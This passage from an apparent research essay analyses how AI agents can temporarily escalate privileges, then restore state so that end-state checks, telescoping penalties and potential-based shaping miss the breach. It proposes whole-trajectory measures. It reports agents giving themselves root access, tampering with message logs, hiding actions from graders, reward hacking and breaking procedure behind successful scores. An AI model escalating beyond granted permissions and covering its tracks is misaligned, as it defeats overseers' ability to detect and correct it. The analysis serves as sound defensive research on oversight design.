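Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models that anyone can download. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that gave them administrator-level authority or let them skip a safety check, and least likely to choose tools that affected more users or systems than necessary.

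Failures made the models much more likely to escalate. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI also tended to begin with an obstacle. OpenAI's cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

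General safety training did little to reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues tried a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. In one model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better, but became less effective after failures. Training specifically against over-privileged tool use reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

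The agents had permission to use all six tools, so the study measured a preference for power rather than unauthorised escalation. It didn't test whether agents would give up or hide their access. The rates are far higher than Anthropic's partly because Yang and colleagues counted a much milder behaviour, in tasks they had designed to provoke it.

### What training rewarded

Anthropic examined how post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on text into an assistant, affected misbehaviour in Mythos Preview. It cut off transcripts just before the model misbehaved, then had versions of the model from before and after post-training continue from that point. Cheating on tasks and "overeagerness", or doing more than the user wanted, increased the most after post-training. Deception, concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly.

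If these results apply to transient privilege escalation, post-training may have made agents more likely to exceed their permissions to finish a task and slightly less likely to hide it. But the categories are broad, and Anthropic did not measure how often agents did both. The comparison is also imperfect because both versions had to continue existing transcripts, which may already have contained subtle misbehaviour.

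Anthropic identified a source for some of the increases. When it searched the training data for phrases and commands typical of a behaviour, it sometimes found examples in which training had reinforced something very similar. It also found a training episode in which the model's internal activity suggested it was working out how to hide certain actions from the grader, although its written reasoning did not mention this.

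OpenAI found similar problems when it reviewed the training behind the Hugging Face incident, including attempts by models to tamper with their own message logs. Over one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access, and changed the time. It received a positive reward, which can reinforce this kind of escalation in later episodes.

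## Why comparing the start and the end misses it

Episode A passes its end-state check because the check uses only the first and last states. The same limit applies to a test of one database field, a comparison of every file on the machine, and a language model judging two snapshots.

### Scores that depend on two states

An end-state score is a function G(s_0, s_N) of the state at the start, s_0, and the state after the last step, s_N. If an episode returns to its starting state, its score is G(s_0, s_0), which is also the score of an agent that did nothing. More generally, any two episodes with the same first and last states get the same score.

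Episode A doesn't return exactly to s_0, because the agent repairs the report. We should therefore compare it with an honest episode in which the agent makes the same repair without ever becoming an administrator. Both episodes start with a broken job and end with a working job and the original permissions, so G gives them the same value. Raising the penalty for leftover changes makes no difference, because neither episode has any.

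In practice, a check reads only part of the state, so the agent has to restore only that part. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to shrink a store of records and deleted some that were under a legal hold. It then put their rows back in the index with invented values, which would satisfy a check that only tested whether the rows were there. The researchers therefore check the size and cryptographic fingerprint of the files themselves, which catches a fake restoration, but an agent that put back exact copies of the files would pass.

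Some training rewards have this form. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, train tool-using agents with a reward that compares the change an agent made between the start and the end with a target change:

R_goal = (required changes made correctly) / (required changes + U)

U is a penalty for unexpected changes, weighted by their size. Suppose the report repair requires three changes. An agent that makes all three and leaves one extra entry on the administrator list scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If it deletes the entry before finishing, it scores 1. StateForge's tools can change only the parts of the state that their designers declared, so its agents may have had little opportunity to escalate. In a less restricted environment, the same formula would give Episode A a score of 1.

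### Charging for gains and refunding losses

A designer might try to solve this by measuring the agent's excess privilege at every step. Let p_t be the excess privilege at step t, with p_0 = 0. At each step, the designer applies a penalty of p_t − p_(t−1), which is positive when the agent gains privilege and negative when it gives some up. A negative penalty acts as a reward, which seems sensible because it gives the agent a reason to hand access back.

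Over the whole episode, the charges add up to:

(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_N − p_(N−1)) = p_N − p_0

Every level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In Episode A, the agent receives a penalty of 4 at step 11 and a credit of 4 at step 14, when its level returns to 0, so the total is 0. Episode D has three penalties and three credits of 4, and Episode B has one penalty and one credit of 1, so their totals are also 0. Only Episode C ends with a penalty, because the agent still has level 4 at the end. Although the designer measured authority at all 40 steps, the verdicts are the same as those of the end-state check.

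Without refunds, the penalty would be 4 for Episode A and 12 for Episode D. But it would also be only 4 for Episode C, so an agent that had become an administrator would not reduce its penalty by giving up the rights. Penalizing the level held at each step, instead of changes in level, avoids both problems.

### The effect of discounting

Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight. The designer chooses a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. The refund in Episode A comes three steps after the charge, so it counts for slightly less and the two no longer cancel exactly. With γ = 0.99, the charge is 4 × 0.99^11 = 3.58 and the refund is 4 × 0.99^14 = 3.47, which leaves about 0.11. The refund still removes about 97% of the charge.

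For any episode that starts and ends with no excess privilege, the amount left over is:

(1 − γ) × (γp_1 + γ²p_2 + … + γ^N p_N)

The second pair of brackets contains a discounted total of the agent's authority at every step, which increases with the level and length of an escalation. But with γ = 0.99 the penalty includes only a hundredth of this total, and with no discounting (γ = 1) it includes none of it.

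Even this small penalty disappears if the designer uses potential-based shaping, introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Shaping means adding rewards that help an agent learn faster. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t) to the reward for each move from one state to the next. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the discounted sum of these additions over an episode of N steps is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), whatever the discount factor.

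If the potential is the level of excess privilege and the designer subtracts the additions as a penalty, the discounted penalties in Episode A (γ = 0.99) are as follows.

| Step reached | Level | Plain difference | Potential-based charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 3.581 | 3.581 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | −0.036 |
| 13 | 4 | 0 | −0.035 |
| 14 | 0 | −3.475 | −3.510 |
| Total | | 0.106 | 0 |

The potential-based version gives the agent a small reward at each step while it holds the access, and a slightly larger reward when it gives the access up. Together, these rewards exactly offset the original penalty.

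Shaping is safe for its intended purpose because the extra rewards cancel out. Grześ explains that researchers had earlier given agents extra reward for reaching a promising area without penalising them for leaving, and the agents learned to visit it repeatedly. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the remedy in the undiscounted case is to make the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. A transient escalation is also a closed loop, from no excess privilege to some and back again, so the shaping rewards and penalties along it also add up to zero.

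Grześ adds that shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged only if the potential of the final state is zero. Under that rule, Episode C would also receive no penalty. Without it, the penalty for Episode C is 4 × 0.99^40 = 2.68. A potential-based penalty therefore either applies only to authority the agent still has at the end, or has no effect on which strategy is best.

### Distance-impact penalties

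In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) deliberately design penalties that depend only on the end of an episode. The penalties are meant to stop agents from causing side effects, meaning changes that nobody asked for. These "distance-impact penalties" use a measure of how far apart two states are, and the paper proves that their size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

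A simple way to get this property is to use the distance from the starting state as the potential. The distance is zero at the start, so the total penalty is γ^N times the distance between the first and last states. An agent that moves away from the starting state and returns by the last step has a total penalty of zero.

Griffin and colleagues wanted to prevent side effects while still letting the agent complete its task, and many tasks require temporary changes. A household robot may have to move a chair to reach a cupboard. If it is penalised for the move even after putting the chair back, it may leave the cupboard alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly aims to penalise side effects but not smaller changes such as "easily reversible movement". In experiments in grid worlds (simple simulated environments made of squares), Griffin and colleagues found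 that their penalties could prevent side effects without stopping agents from completing their tasks.

Another method, which *Be Considerate* (2021) attributes to Krakovna and colleagues, rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Without discounting, the simplest version adds this reward only in the final state. An agent that gained administrator rights and then gave them up would receive the same reward as one that never had them, as long as both could do the same tasks afterwards.

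Ignoring reversed changes makes more sense for chairs than for permissions. Moving a chair back undoes most of the effects of moving it, but revoking an agent's access to a file doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Designers could try to fix this by counting the agent's context as part of the state, but then every file the agent read for legitimate reasons would also increase the distance between the start and end states.

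### What a final-state penalty rewards

A check that misses transient escalation may also encourage it if designers use the check in training. The argument has five premises:

1. Unauthorised access makes the agent more likely to complete its task.
2. The agent can restore everything the check reads.
3. Restoring it costs less than the agent gains from the access.
4. The reward penalises only excess privilege that remains in the final state.
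5. Training finds the strategy with the highest average reward.

If all of these are true, the agent learns in training to escalate and then restore the original state. Suppose completing the task earns a reward of 1, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time without extra access and 90% with it. Restoring the state reduces the reward by 0.05, for example because it uses up steps, and the penalty for leaving excess privilege in place is 1.

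| Strategy | Chance of success | Cost of restoring | Final-state penalty | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within permissions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Escalate, then restore | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Escalate and keep the access | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

With no penalty, the agent's best strategy would be to escalate and keep the access, for a return of 0.9. With any penalty above 0.05, it would do better to restore the original state after escalating. Raising the penalty to 10 would reduce the return from keeping the access to −9.1, but the return from restoring would still be 0.85. In this example, the penalty can make the agent clean up but doesn't stop it from escalating.

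Whether the access helps depends on the task. An agent that can repair the report equally well within its permissions gets 0.9 for doing so and 0.85 for escalating, so it has no reason to escalate. The access has to raise the chance of success by enough to outweigh what the agent loses by restoring the original state. This is most likely when the permitted route is blocked. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the ordinary tool for a content system was temporarily down for maintenance, and the small model Qwen3-4B took this as a reason to use an administrative override tool. Li and Shi (2026) argue more generally in *RLVP* that breaking rules often increases apparent success, because shortcuts tend to resolve tasks faster. One of their examples is an agent that skips a bank's required authentication steps.

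An agent can't always restore the original state. It can usually delete an entry from a list of administrators, but it can't unsend an email, and it can't restore the checked state if that includes a log it can't edit. Even when restoration is possible, it may fail. If it fails in a fraction f of episodes, the average return from trying is 0.85 − f, so staying within permissions is better once f exceeds 0.35. With a penalty of 10, that threshold falls to 0.035. A large penalty can therefore deter agents that often fail to restore the state, but it does little to deter those that rarely fail.

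Legitimate training may make agents better at restoring a changed state. In a third of StateForge's demonstrations, the software that runs the episode disturbs the environment partway through, for example by overwriting an update the agent has finished. The agent must repair the damage before the episode ends, when the software compares the state with the original. This skill is useful in ordinary work, but an agent that learns it may also be good at reversing its own unauthorised changes.

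Restoring the original state may take an agent little extra work. Removing one permission may take a single command, whereas StateForge's tasks average 69 tool calls. Fei and colleagues base 90% of the reinforcement-learning reward on the state change and 10% on correct formatting, with no penalty for extra calls. Restoration would be harder for an agent that was close to its step limit or had changed many things in different places.

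StateForge's reward penalises only the final state, but some designers also use information from the steps in between. *EnvOpt* (2026), a system that improves training environments, found that the verifier for a task about archiving files before deleting them passed runs that created an extra, forbidden archive. The repaired verifier compares the complete final filesystem with the expected one and also audits the agent's actions. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, saves a snapshot after every tool call and so records "even transient mutations that are later overwritten".

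Snapshots of files would still miss an agent that only read something. In one task in *Signed RL Environments* (2026), an agent must replace an old key in three files. A careful agent would check for leftover copies of the old key, but two of the places it might search are off limits. Searching them changes nothing, so the grader needs evidence of what the agent opened. The designers test their graders with scripted cheats that must score 0, and also check real episodes against their records.

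### Whether training would discover the strategy

Training can reinforce a behavior only if the model tries it. An agent that escalates its privileges and restores the original state once in 1,000 episodes will do so about 33 times in a training run of 33,000 episodes, the size of the customer-service experiment by Zhao and colleagues. If it does so once in 100,000 episodes, the chance that it happens at all in that run is about 28%.

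The final-state penalty also makes it harder at first for an agent to discover the full strategy of escalating and then restoring the original state. An agent that escalates but doesn't clean up gets −0.1 on average, so it may learn to stop escalating before it learns to restore. With the numbers above, escalating earns more on average than staying within permissions only if the agent cleans up in more than about 63% of the episodes in which it escalates. A model that starts below that level may settle on staying within its permissions, while one that already tends to clean up, perhaps because of its earlier training, could learn the full strategy quickly.

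Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, suggests that rare strategies can spread. *SimHack* (2026) describes training as able to discover hacks that are rare at first and "rapidly amplify them", and tries to predict when at least half of a model's attempts will involve hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on identical tasks and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. This is only one pair of models, and hacking a test is often simpler than gaining access, using it and restoring the state.

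Once an agent has learned the strategy, an outcome reward may not discourage it. Li and Shi point out that training methods that compare several attempts at the same task provide no learning signal when every attempt gets the same reward. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, even if some of them involved a reversed escalation. In their experiments on simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. These rules, such as not repeating a request that had just been refused, did not affect the outcome.

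The premise about discovery is therefore the least certain. The known cases support parts of it. OpenAI did reward an agent for giving itself root access, but the agent didn't need to restore anything to get the reward. The argument describes an incentive, and how strongly a model responds to it depends on the habits it already has when training starts.

### Violations behind successful scores

Outcome scores miss many violations, though most of the ones researchers have counted are much milder than privilege escalation. Sharma and colleagues used their tool, AgentPex, to examine 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect reward on τ²-Bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%).

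The most common violation across all the Claude runs was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which the agent's instructions prohibited. In other cases, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Another model, o4-mini, came closest to misusing its authority when, in seven instances, it changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identities. AgentPex uses language models to extract and apply the rules. People checked 13 violations it had flagged in one category and found that all were genuine.

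Cao and colleagues call a success "corrupt" if the agent reaches the correct final state but fails at least one of six checks on how it got there. The checks cover whether the agent followed policy, described the policy accurately, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76% of Mistral-Large-3's in the retail tasks and 78% in the airline tasks. A language model did the checking. The researchers reviewed by hand all 131 airline successes it had judged corrupt and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them for each model.

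Most of these were procedural faults. Mistral-Large-3 often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds. GPT-5's most common fault was breaking policy, which included taking actions the airline's rules didn't allow, but breaking a refund rule isn't the same as gaining new authority over a computer system. The results show how much misconduct a correct final state can hide, but they don't estimate how often agents escalate their privileges and then restore the state.

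*BenchShield* (2026) gives an example closer to unauthorised access. The task involved deciding which database entries refer to the same thing. An agent that copied the answers from labels that had leaked into the task's files received the same reward as one that built a working program from the data it had been given.

Safety studies can also miss violations that an agent reverses before the final check. Lee and colleagues gave agents three tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to release new software without the release manager's approval. Prompts telling the agents to keep going until the task was finished raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The researchers counted a violation only if their tests found evidence of it in the final state, such as a missing protected record or a changed configuration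 file.

This method catches every agent that completes the task, because completing it requires breaking the rule. But an agent could switch off the approval check, find that the release still failed, switch the check back on and give up. The final state would not show this, so the true rates of rule-breaking may be higher than the reported ones.

*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It covers tasks involving non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are records of ownership on a blockchain. An owner can approve another account to transfer an NFT, so an approval is a privilege, although here the agent grants it to someone else instead of taking it for itself. The paper examines 254 trajectories in which an agent grants an approval and later revokes it. A grader that compared the first and last states missed 239 of them (94%), while one that replayed the full trajectory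 caught all 254.

The researchers had constructed those trajectories as test cases, and agents' own mistakes were usually easier to detect. In 3,195 episodes with 15 models, a grader that read only the final state passed 63 episodes that the full-trajectory grader failed, 43 of which involved forbidden approvals. Comparing the final state with the starting state reduced the missed failures to 23, only seven of which involved forbidden approvals or changed rights. So in this benchmark, the comparison caught most of what the simpler check missed. Training agents against the comparison would give them the incentive to reverse an approval, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

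## Measuring excess privilege over the whole episode

A designer can catch transient escalation by scoring the agent's excess privilege at every step, as long as giving access back doesn't cancel the excess already counted. There are several ways to combine the 40 per-step levels into one number, and which of the four episodes scores worst depends on the method.

### Four measures

As before, p_t is the excess privilege at step t, p_0 is 0, and N is the number of steps.

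- Final excess is p_N.
- Peak excess is the largest of p_1, p_2, …, p_N.
- Summed excess is p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N.
- Total gains is the sum of max(p_t − p_(t−1), 0) over all steps. It adds up every rise in the level and ignores every fall.

| Episode | Final excess | Peak excess | Summed excess | Total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: administrator for 3 steps, then restored | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| B: neighbouring project's files for 20 steps, then restored | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
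| C: administrator from step 11 to the end | 4 | 4 | 120 | 4 |
| D: administrator three times, one step each | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Final excess gives Episodes A, B and D the same score as an honest repair. Peak excess, summed excess and total gains are trajectory-integrated measures, which use the level at every step. Each is above zero if the agent had excess privilege at any step, so any of them would flag all four episodes if the levels are right.

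The measures differ on severity. Peak excess gives A, C and D the same score, although the agent in C was an administrator for ten times as long as the agent in A. Total gains also gives A and C the same score, but it scores D three times as high as A, although the agents in A and D both had administrator rights for three steps. There is some case for the higher score, because the agent in D broke its limits on three occasions. Summed excess gives C by far the highest score, but it ranks B above A, which is hard to defend if reading a neighbour's files is a minor breach and an administrator can do almost anything.

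Total gains has a precedent in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), which models a computer's permissions as a table of who holds which rights to which objects. A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right in a cell that didn't contain it, even if the same command then deletes it. In one example, a command gives a process the right to read a file and then removes that right, leaving the table unchanged. This still counts as a leak, because in a real system the process would copy data from the file between the two operations.

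### What each measure encourages

Penalising summed excess in the training reward gives the agent a reason to drop access as soon as it has finished, because every further step adds to the score. But short, powerful escalations receive only a small penalty. An agent that copies an entire database as administrator in one step scores 4, while an agent that opens five harmless files in the neighbouring project, one per step, scores 5.

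Peak excess does not increase with further time at the same privilege level. After one step as administrator, the agent can keep the rights for the rest of the episode, and read the neighbouring project's files as well, without raising its score. Economists who study law enforcement call the missing incentive *marginal deterrence*. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000.

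Scoring an agent on total gains discourages it from giving up access it may need again. Suppose the agent needs administrator rights at steps 11, 20 and 30. Its total gains are 12 if it gives up the rights after each use, as in Episode D, but only 4 if it keeps the rights from step 11 to step 30. Summed excess has the opposite effect, because the score is 12 if the agent gives up the rights each time and 80 if it keeps them.

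A designer can combine the two by penalizing the agent *a* for each unit of summed excess and *b* for each unit of total gains. Suppose an agent has access at level *L* and won't need it for the next *k* steps. Keeping it adds *a* × *L* × *k* to the penalty, while giving it up and regaining it later adds *b* × *L*. Giving it up therefore leads to a smaller penalty whenever *k* is greater than *b*/*a*. If *b* is five times *a*, the agent should give up any access that will go unused for more than five steps.

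Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate combination for agents that lease extra authority. The cost grows with the power of the authority the agent holds, and unused authority adds to it. Each request raises the cost of later ones, so the pattern in Episode D would cost more than a single escalation. Some combinations of authority have an infinite cost, so no benefit to the task could justify them. Costs are deducted from a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see each action's cost before choosing.

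### Weighting by severity and by use

The awkward ranking of Episodes A and B comes from giving administrator rights a 4. If the security team gives them a 10 instead, A scores 30 in summed excess and B still scores 20. A ranks above B once administrator rights are rated more than about 6.7 times as severe as reading the neighbouring project's files.

Researchers generally set these scales by hand. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), for example, some tools that write data are labeled with a severity of 3 or 4 out of 10, and some administrative tools with 8 or 9. On that scale, administering a system is only two or three times as severe as writing to it.

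A single scale can also hide large differences. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for software developers. Microsoft gives almost every permission in Graph, its interface to business data and accounts, a privilege level from 1 to 4. Either of two permissions is enough for a program that needs to list and create permission grants. Both are at level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and the other reaches 11.

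Some pairs of permissions have no single correct ranking by risk. A program that needs to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either a BigQuery permission or a read-only permission for the whole cloud platform. By Xu's count, the BigQuery permission covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The read-only permission covers 565 operations, 61 of which change something. Someone worried about privacy might prefer the BigQuery permission, while someone worried about damage might prefer the read-only one. Xu compared 150 such pairs from Google on four measures of risk. For 28.7% of them, two of the measures gave opposite rankings.

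Designers must also choose whether to score the access an agent has or the access it uses. Yang and colleagues count only the tools an agent uses. *OverAct* (2026) divides the number of tools an agent called by the number the task needed, so an agent that needed one tool and called three scores 3. This ratio can mislead, because an agent that skips a necessary tool and calls an unnecessary one instead still scores 1. *OverAct* therefore also checks whether the agent completed the task and adds up the categories of personal data that the unnecessary calls reached.

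A measure that counts only use gives a score of zero to an agent that makes itself an administrator and then does nothing with the rights, even though an attacker could have exploited them in the meantime. Counting only access gives the same score to an agent that opens one payroll file and an agent that opens all of them. Adding a small penalty for each step at which the agent holds excess access, and a larger one for each unauthorised use, would separate all of these cases.

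### A reward based on peak excess

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) uses a combined measure of excess privilege in a training reward. The software scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting effects. For each kind, it takes the highest score in the episode and subtracts the amount the task needs. Restoring the original state doesn't lower that peak, so the agent is still penalized for a temporary escalation. The reward also penalizes excess authority at each step, but this penalty is capped, and further excess doesn't increase it once the agent reaches the cap.

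Tu and Tu trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks. On 500 other tasks, the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded without using excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The share in which it succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

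The training had little effect on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which is a different kind of test. With the standard prompt, the model chose over-privileged tools in 45.2% of tasks before training and 45.0% after. The rate fell to 38% after further training on 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark. Tu and Tu chose the weights in the reward by hand and didn't test major changes to them. They also didn't compare different ways of calculating excess authority, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using the peak.

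### CreepScope

Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of total and final excess. They designed CreepScope to measure privilege creep, their term for an agent keeping a permission after the last step that needs it. The agent got the permission for a good reason, so it hasn't broken into anything.

For each step t, they compare two sets. A_t contains the permissions that the agent can reach just before it acts, and P*_t contains the smallest set of permissions that the step requires. *Capability-Step Exposure* (CSE) counts the permissions that are in A_t but not in P*_t, and adds up the counts over all T steps:

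CSE = |A_1 \ P*_1| + |A_2 \ P*_2| + … + |A_T \ P*_T|

*Residual Privilege Debt* (RPD) is the number of permissions that the agent can still reach after the episode ends, or |A_(T+1)|. CSE is instead summed over the whole episode, with every permission given a weight of 1. Yu and colleagues also define a weighted CSE that multiplies each unnecessary permission by its severity and by the length of the step.

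In their worked example, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each of these three steps needs a different permission. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, two of them are unnecessary at every step, so its CSE is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, its CSE is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Either way, it finishes with all three permissions, so its RPD is 3. If each permission expires at the end of its step, which Yu and colleagues call a *step lease*, both scores are 0.

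They then compared four policies on 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. A program replayed each workflow twice under each policy, once normally and once with an attack that tried to use a permission after its last legitimate use, for a total of 96 runs. The table gives averages for the normal runs and divides CSE by why the permission was unnecessary.

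| Policy | CSE | Not needed yet | No longer needed | Never needed | RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the domain, throughout | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Every permission the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Each permission from first use to the end | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack could reach its target permission in every run except those with step leases. No AI model took part in the replay, and the results follow directly from each policy's rules. They therefore confirm that the calculations work but aren't evidence of how agents behave. They also show that a high CSE can have different causes. An agent's operators could reduce CSE from 117.33 to 13 by granting fewer permissions and granting them later, but the agent would still keep old permissions for as long as before.

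The mail experiment with Qwen2 7B described earlier compared the same four policies. Yu and colleagues ran each policy three times with the malicious instruction and three times without it, making 24 episodes in all. The model tried to send the unauthorised second message in all 12 episodes that included the instruction, so the three step-lease episodes ended differently only because the lease blocked the attempt. After each block, the model archived the original message, and it completed the required actions in all 24 episodes. The three repetitions of each setting produced the same sequence of events, so they add little evidence about how much the model's behaviour varies.

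Step leases worked this well because Yu and colleagues had written the workflows and knew which permission each step needed. Researchers call such a source of correct answers an *oracle*. An operator's software would have to work out the permission from the task and the agent's plan, and it would sometimes block a necessary action or allow an unnecessary one. The score of zero is therefore the best a step lease could achieve.

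Every policy in the replay that had a positive CSE also had a positive RPD. Transient escalation produces a positive CSE but leaves no excess privilege at the end, so an auditor who reported only RPD would miss it. To detect it with CSE, the auditor has to compare the agent's access with what the operators authorised instead of what the step required. Otherwise, an authorised permission that the agent doesn't currently need adds to CSE, even though the agent hasn't escalated.

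### How large the penalty has to be

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) assumes that people commit a harmful act only if they gain more from it than the penalty they expect. By the same condition, the expected penalty for excess privilege must at least equal the agent's gain from it. In the earlier example of a final-state penalty, escalating and then restoring the original state raised the agent's average return from 0.5 to 0.85, a gain of 0.35.

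If the escalation looks like Episode A, its summed excess is 12, so the penalty per unit must exceed 0.35/12, or about 0.029. At 0.03 per unit, the total penalty is 0.36 and the agent's return falls to 0.49, slightly worse than if it had stayed within its permissions.

That penalty rate no longer works if the agent learns to do everything in one step. Its summed excess is then 4, so the penalty is 0.12 and its return is 0.73. To deter this shorter escalation, the designer has to set the rate above 0.35/4, or 0.0875 per unit. Episode A also scores 4 on peak excess and total gains, so those measures require the same rate for it, but the agent can't reduce the penalty under them by being quicker.

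Errors in detection raise the necessary penalty further. Polinsky and Shavell show that a penalty deters less when the authorities miss violations, and also when they punish innocent people, because the advantage of obeying the law shrinks. Suppose the monitor misses a share m of escalations and wrongly charges the same penalty in a share w of honest episodes. The penalty F then deters the agent only if:

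(1 − m − w) × F > 0.35

If the monitor misses 20% of escalations and wrongly penalizes 10% of honest episodes, F must exceed 0.5. For Episode A, that threshold is about 0.042 per unit of summed excess.

The training algorithm affects how much the size of the penalty matters. The method in the customer-service experiment divides each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a task succeed and the agent escalated in only one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.36 or 0.001, because the division cancels out its size. A small penalty is therefore enough to discourage escalation on tasks that the agent can reliably complete without it. On harder tasks, where some attempts fail, the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the difference in reward between success and failure. Tu and Tu used a version of the method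 without the division, so in their training a smaller penalty always had a smaller effect.

Designers rarely know in advance how much an agent will gain from escalating. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that penalty methods often need large coefficients that depend on the problem, and that these can make an agent overly cautious. The alternative recommended in *Position* (2025) is to set a limit and let the training process adjust the price. The price rises while the average violation is above the limit and can fall again once it is below. In one small image-free way of stating the idea for agents, the update after each batch of episodes would be:

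new price = max(0, old price + rate × (average summed excess − limit))

In a classification experiment in *Position*, this method met its limit with 84% accuracy, while the fixed penalty that came closest to the limit gave 74%. A drawback of limiting the average is that an agent can stay within a limit of 0.12 while repeating Episode A once in every 100 episodes.

### When the list of authorised access is wrong

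A mistake in the list of authorised access makes the score wrong. Suppose the report repair needs administrator rights for ten steps, and the operators would have agreed to this, but nobody added it to the list. At 0.03 per unit, the penalty is 10 × 4 × 0.03 = 1.2. The reward for completing the repair is only 1, so the agent's return is −0.2, less than the 0 it would get by giving up. An agent trained on many tasks like this would learn to abandon legitimate work.

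Raising the penalty to deter one-step escalations also raises the penalty for these mistakes. At 0.09 per unit of summed excess, the penalty for the same ten steps is 3.6. A combined penalty of 0.015 per unit of summed excess and 0.075 per unit of total gains works better here. The penalty for a one-step escalation to administrator is then 0.36, which is still enough to deter it. The penalty for the ten unlisted steps is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so completing the repair is barely worthwhile.

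A list can also allow too much. If it includes administrator rights for the whole episode, Episodes A, C and D all score zero on every measure. Both kinds of mistake are likely if operators ask a language model to write the list. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this on 120 command-line tasks whose correct permissions have been reviewed by people. According to Tu and Tu's summary, leading models can leave out access that a task needs while granting access that it doesn't.

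Even a careful list may exclude an equally good choice. Xu found that about 30% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, and 3.2% of comparable Google tasks, had two or more minimal sets of permissions. Each of these sets was enough for the task, and none contained another. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' permission tables, so the rates for agents' real work may differ. If a list contains only one of the minimal sets, an agent that uses another is penalized for a reasonable decision. Operators can avoid this by listing every acceptable set and measuring the excess against the one closest to the agent's access.

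Some minimal sets are better choices than others. Xu asked six leading models to choose among lists of permissions that were all sufficient, some of them larger than necessary. The models chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of the decisions another option was at least as safe on all four measures of risk and safer on at least one. These choices would score zero against a list that accepts every minimal set.

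Operators can also give the agent a way to correct the list during the episode. Tu and Tu's reward includes a bonus for correctly referring a decision to a person. If the agent in the repair example asked for administrator rights and a person approved them, the ten steps would no longer count as excess. This works only if someone answers in time and the agent can't earn the bonus by asking about everything.

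### What the measures can miss

All these measures depend on knowing the agent's effective authority at each step. Suppose the agent in Episode A became an administrator by reading a password, and still has the password after removing itself from the list of administrators. It can become an administrator again at any time, so its level should arguably stay at 4 until someone changes the password. Its summed excess would then be 120 instead of 12, the same as in Episode C, and its final excess would be 4 instead of 0.

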